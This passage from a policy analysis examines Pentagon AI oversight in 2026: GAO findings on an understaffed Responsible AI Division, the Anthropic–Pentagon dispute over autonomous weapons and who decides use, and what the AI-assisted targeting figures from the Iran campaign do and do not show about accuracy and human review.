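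GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. GAO's warning that weapons may reach troops with undocumented faults rests largely on interviews with the remaining staff, who know the work best but also have reason to object to the cuts. Comparing the serious faults that soldiers discovered after fielding in the years before and after 2025 would provide better evidence, but it will take time and require someone to record those faults.

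### Seven empty posts in the responsible AI office

The Pentagon's AI office has a Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) summarises GAO's findings from October 2026. In February, the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete. A working council that was meant to settle problems across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, because the division was busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI.

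The division has three people for the Pentagon's 378 recorded uses of AI, or 126 uses each. The services and agencies do most of the testing, but they need central guidance, and three people can write only a limited amount of it. GAO adds that the division's job includes easing policy barriers as well as rigorous assessment, so the same small staff must both speed up adoption and check it.

The shortage should worry supporters of speed too. The Pentagon says it has a responsible AI programme because people adopt systems faster when they trust them. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI".

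### Anthropic, the Pentagon and who decides

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over these matters became public in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons and also objected to domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede", according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026).

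Anthropic based its position on the current state of the technology. In its statement, it called partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and accepted that fully autonomous weapons might become critical to national defence. But it said that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, and that using them there would endanger troops and civilians. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but said the Pentagon had not accepted.

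The Pentagon's answer was mainly about authority. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had no interest in using the technology for autonomous weapons but wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He argued that a supplier's restrictions could jeopardise critical operations and put troops at risk. Trump took the same view in his June memorandum, which told agencies to make sure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that the armed forces depend on. On this view, elected leaders and the chain of command should decide how to fight because they, unlike a company, answer to the public.

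Anthropic and the Pentagon were partly answering different questions, namely whether the models are reliable enough and who should decide how they are used. Anthropic could be right that the models are too unreliable even if the Pentagon is right that the government, not a company, should have the final say. A lawful weapon can still fail at its mission, so the word "lawful" does not settle whether the models are reliable enough.

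Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon is an ideal judge of reliability. Anthropic knows its model well, and its refusal put business at risk, which makes its warning more credible than an ordinary sales claim. But it may not know the mission, the other sensors or the safeguards around the model, and it can benefit from a reputation for caution. The Pentagon knows the mission, but it is also the customer and wants to move quickly. It can fairly reply to Anthropic that its own rules require tests and a senior review for most autonomous weapons, though Trump's memorandum ordered a rewrite of those rules.

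Independent testers could settle the factual part of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. They would need a defined task, such as choosing among vehicles on a marked stretch of road, and an agreed limit on wrong attacks. If the model stayed within the limit, Anthropic's objection would no longer hold for that task. If it exceeded the limit, the Pentagon would have its own reason not to use the model for it.

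### What the Iran campaign can and cannot show

Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran, is the obvious example for both sides. Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command used Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Over 38 days, US forces made 13,000 strikes, or about 340 a day.

The public has only partial information about the testing behind this. Maven's image-recognition models had been in use for years, but the Pentagon's test manual set no procedure for a language model such as Claude. The campaign figures do not show whether anyone had tested Maven, Claude and a tired staff together beforehand. Such tests may well be secret, so the lack of public reports does not mean that nobody ran them.

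The figures measure speed, and supporters of early fielding can fairly use them to show that the system worked at scale under wartime pressure. They do not measure accuracy, because a strike on the wrong building still counts towards the 13,000. They also do not show how many targets the software proposed, how many of those officers rejected, or how many targets planners had prepared before the war. Kane and Chaudhry say that the opening pace was more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but other changes in weapons and intelligence over the 23 years between the wars could explain some of the difference.

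The quality of human review is equally unclear, because the target totals do not include the number of reviewers or the time they took. If an officer spends ten minutes on each target, checking 1,000 takes 167 hours, or 21 officers working eight-hour shifts. Maven has since reached 5,000 targets a day, according to a book on the project that Kane and Chaudhry cite. Spending ten minutes on each of those would require 104 officers.

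Investigators could still use the campaign as evidence if they had the record of what the software recommended and what officers changed, along with independent information about what each strike hit. If they chose 299 strikes at random and found that every one had hit a correct target, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 1 per cent of all the strikes had hit a wrong one. This result would measure the combined performance of the software and the staff.
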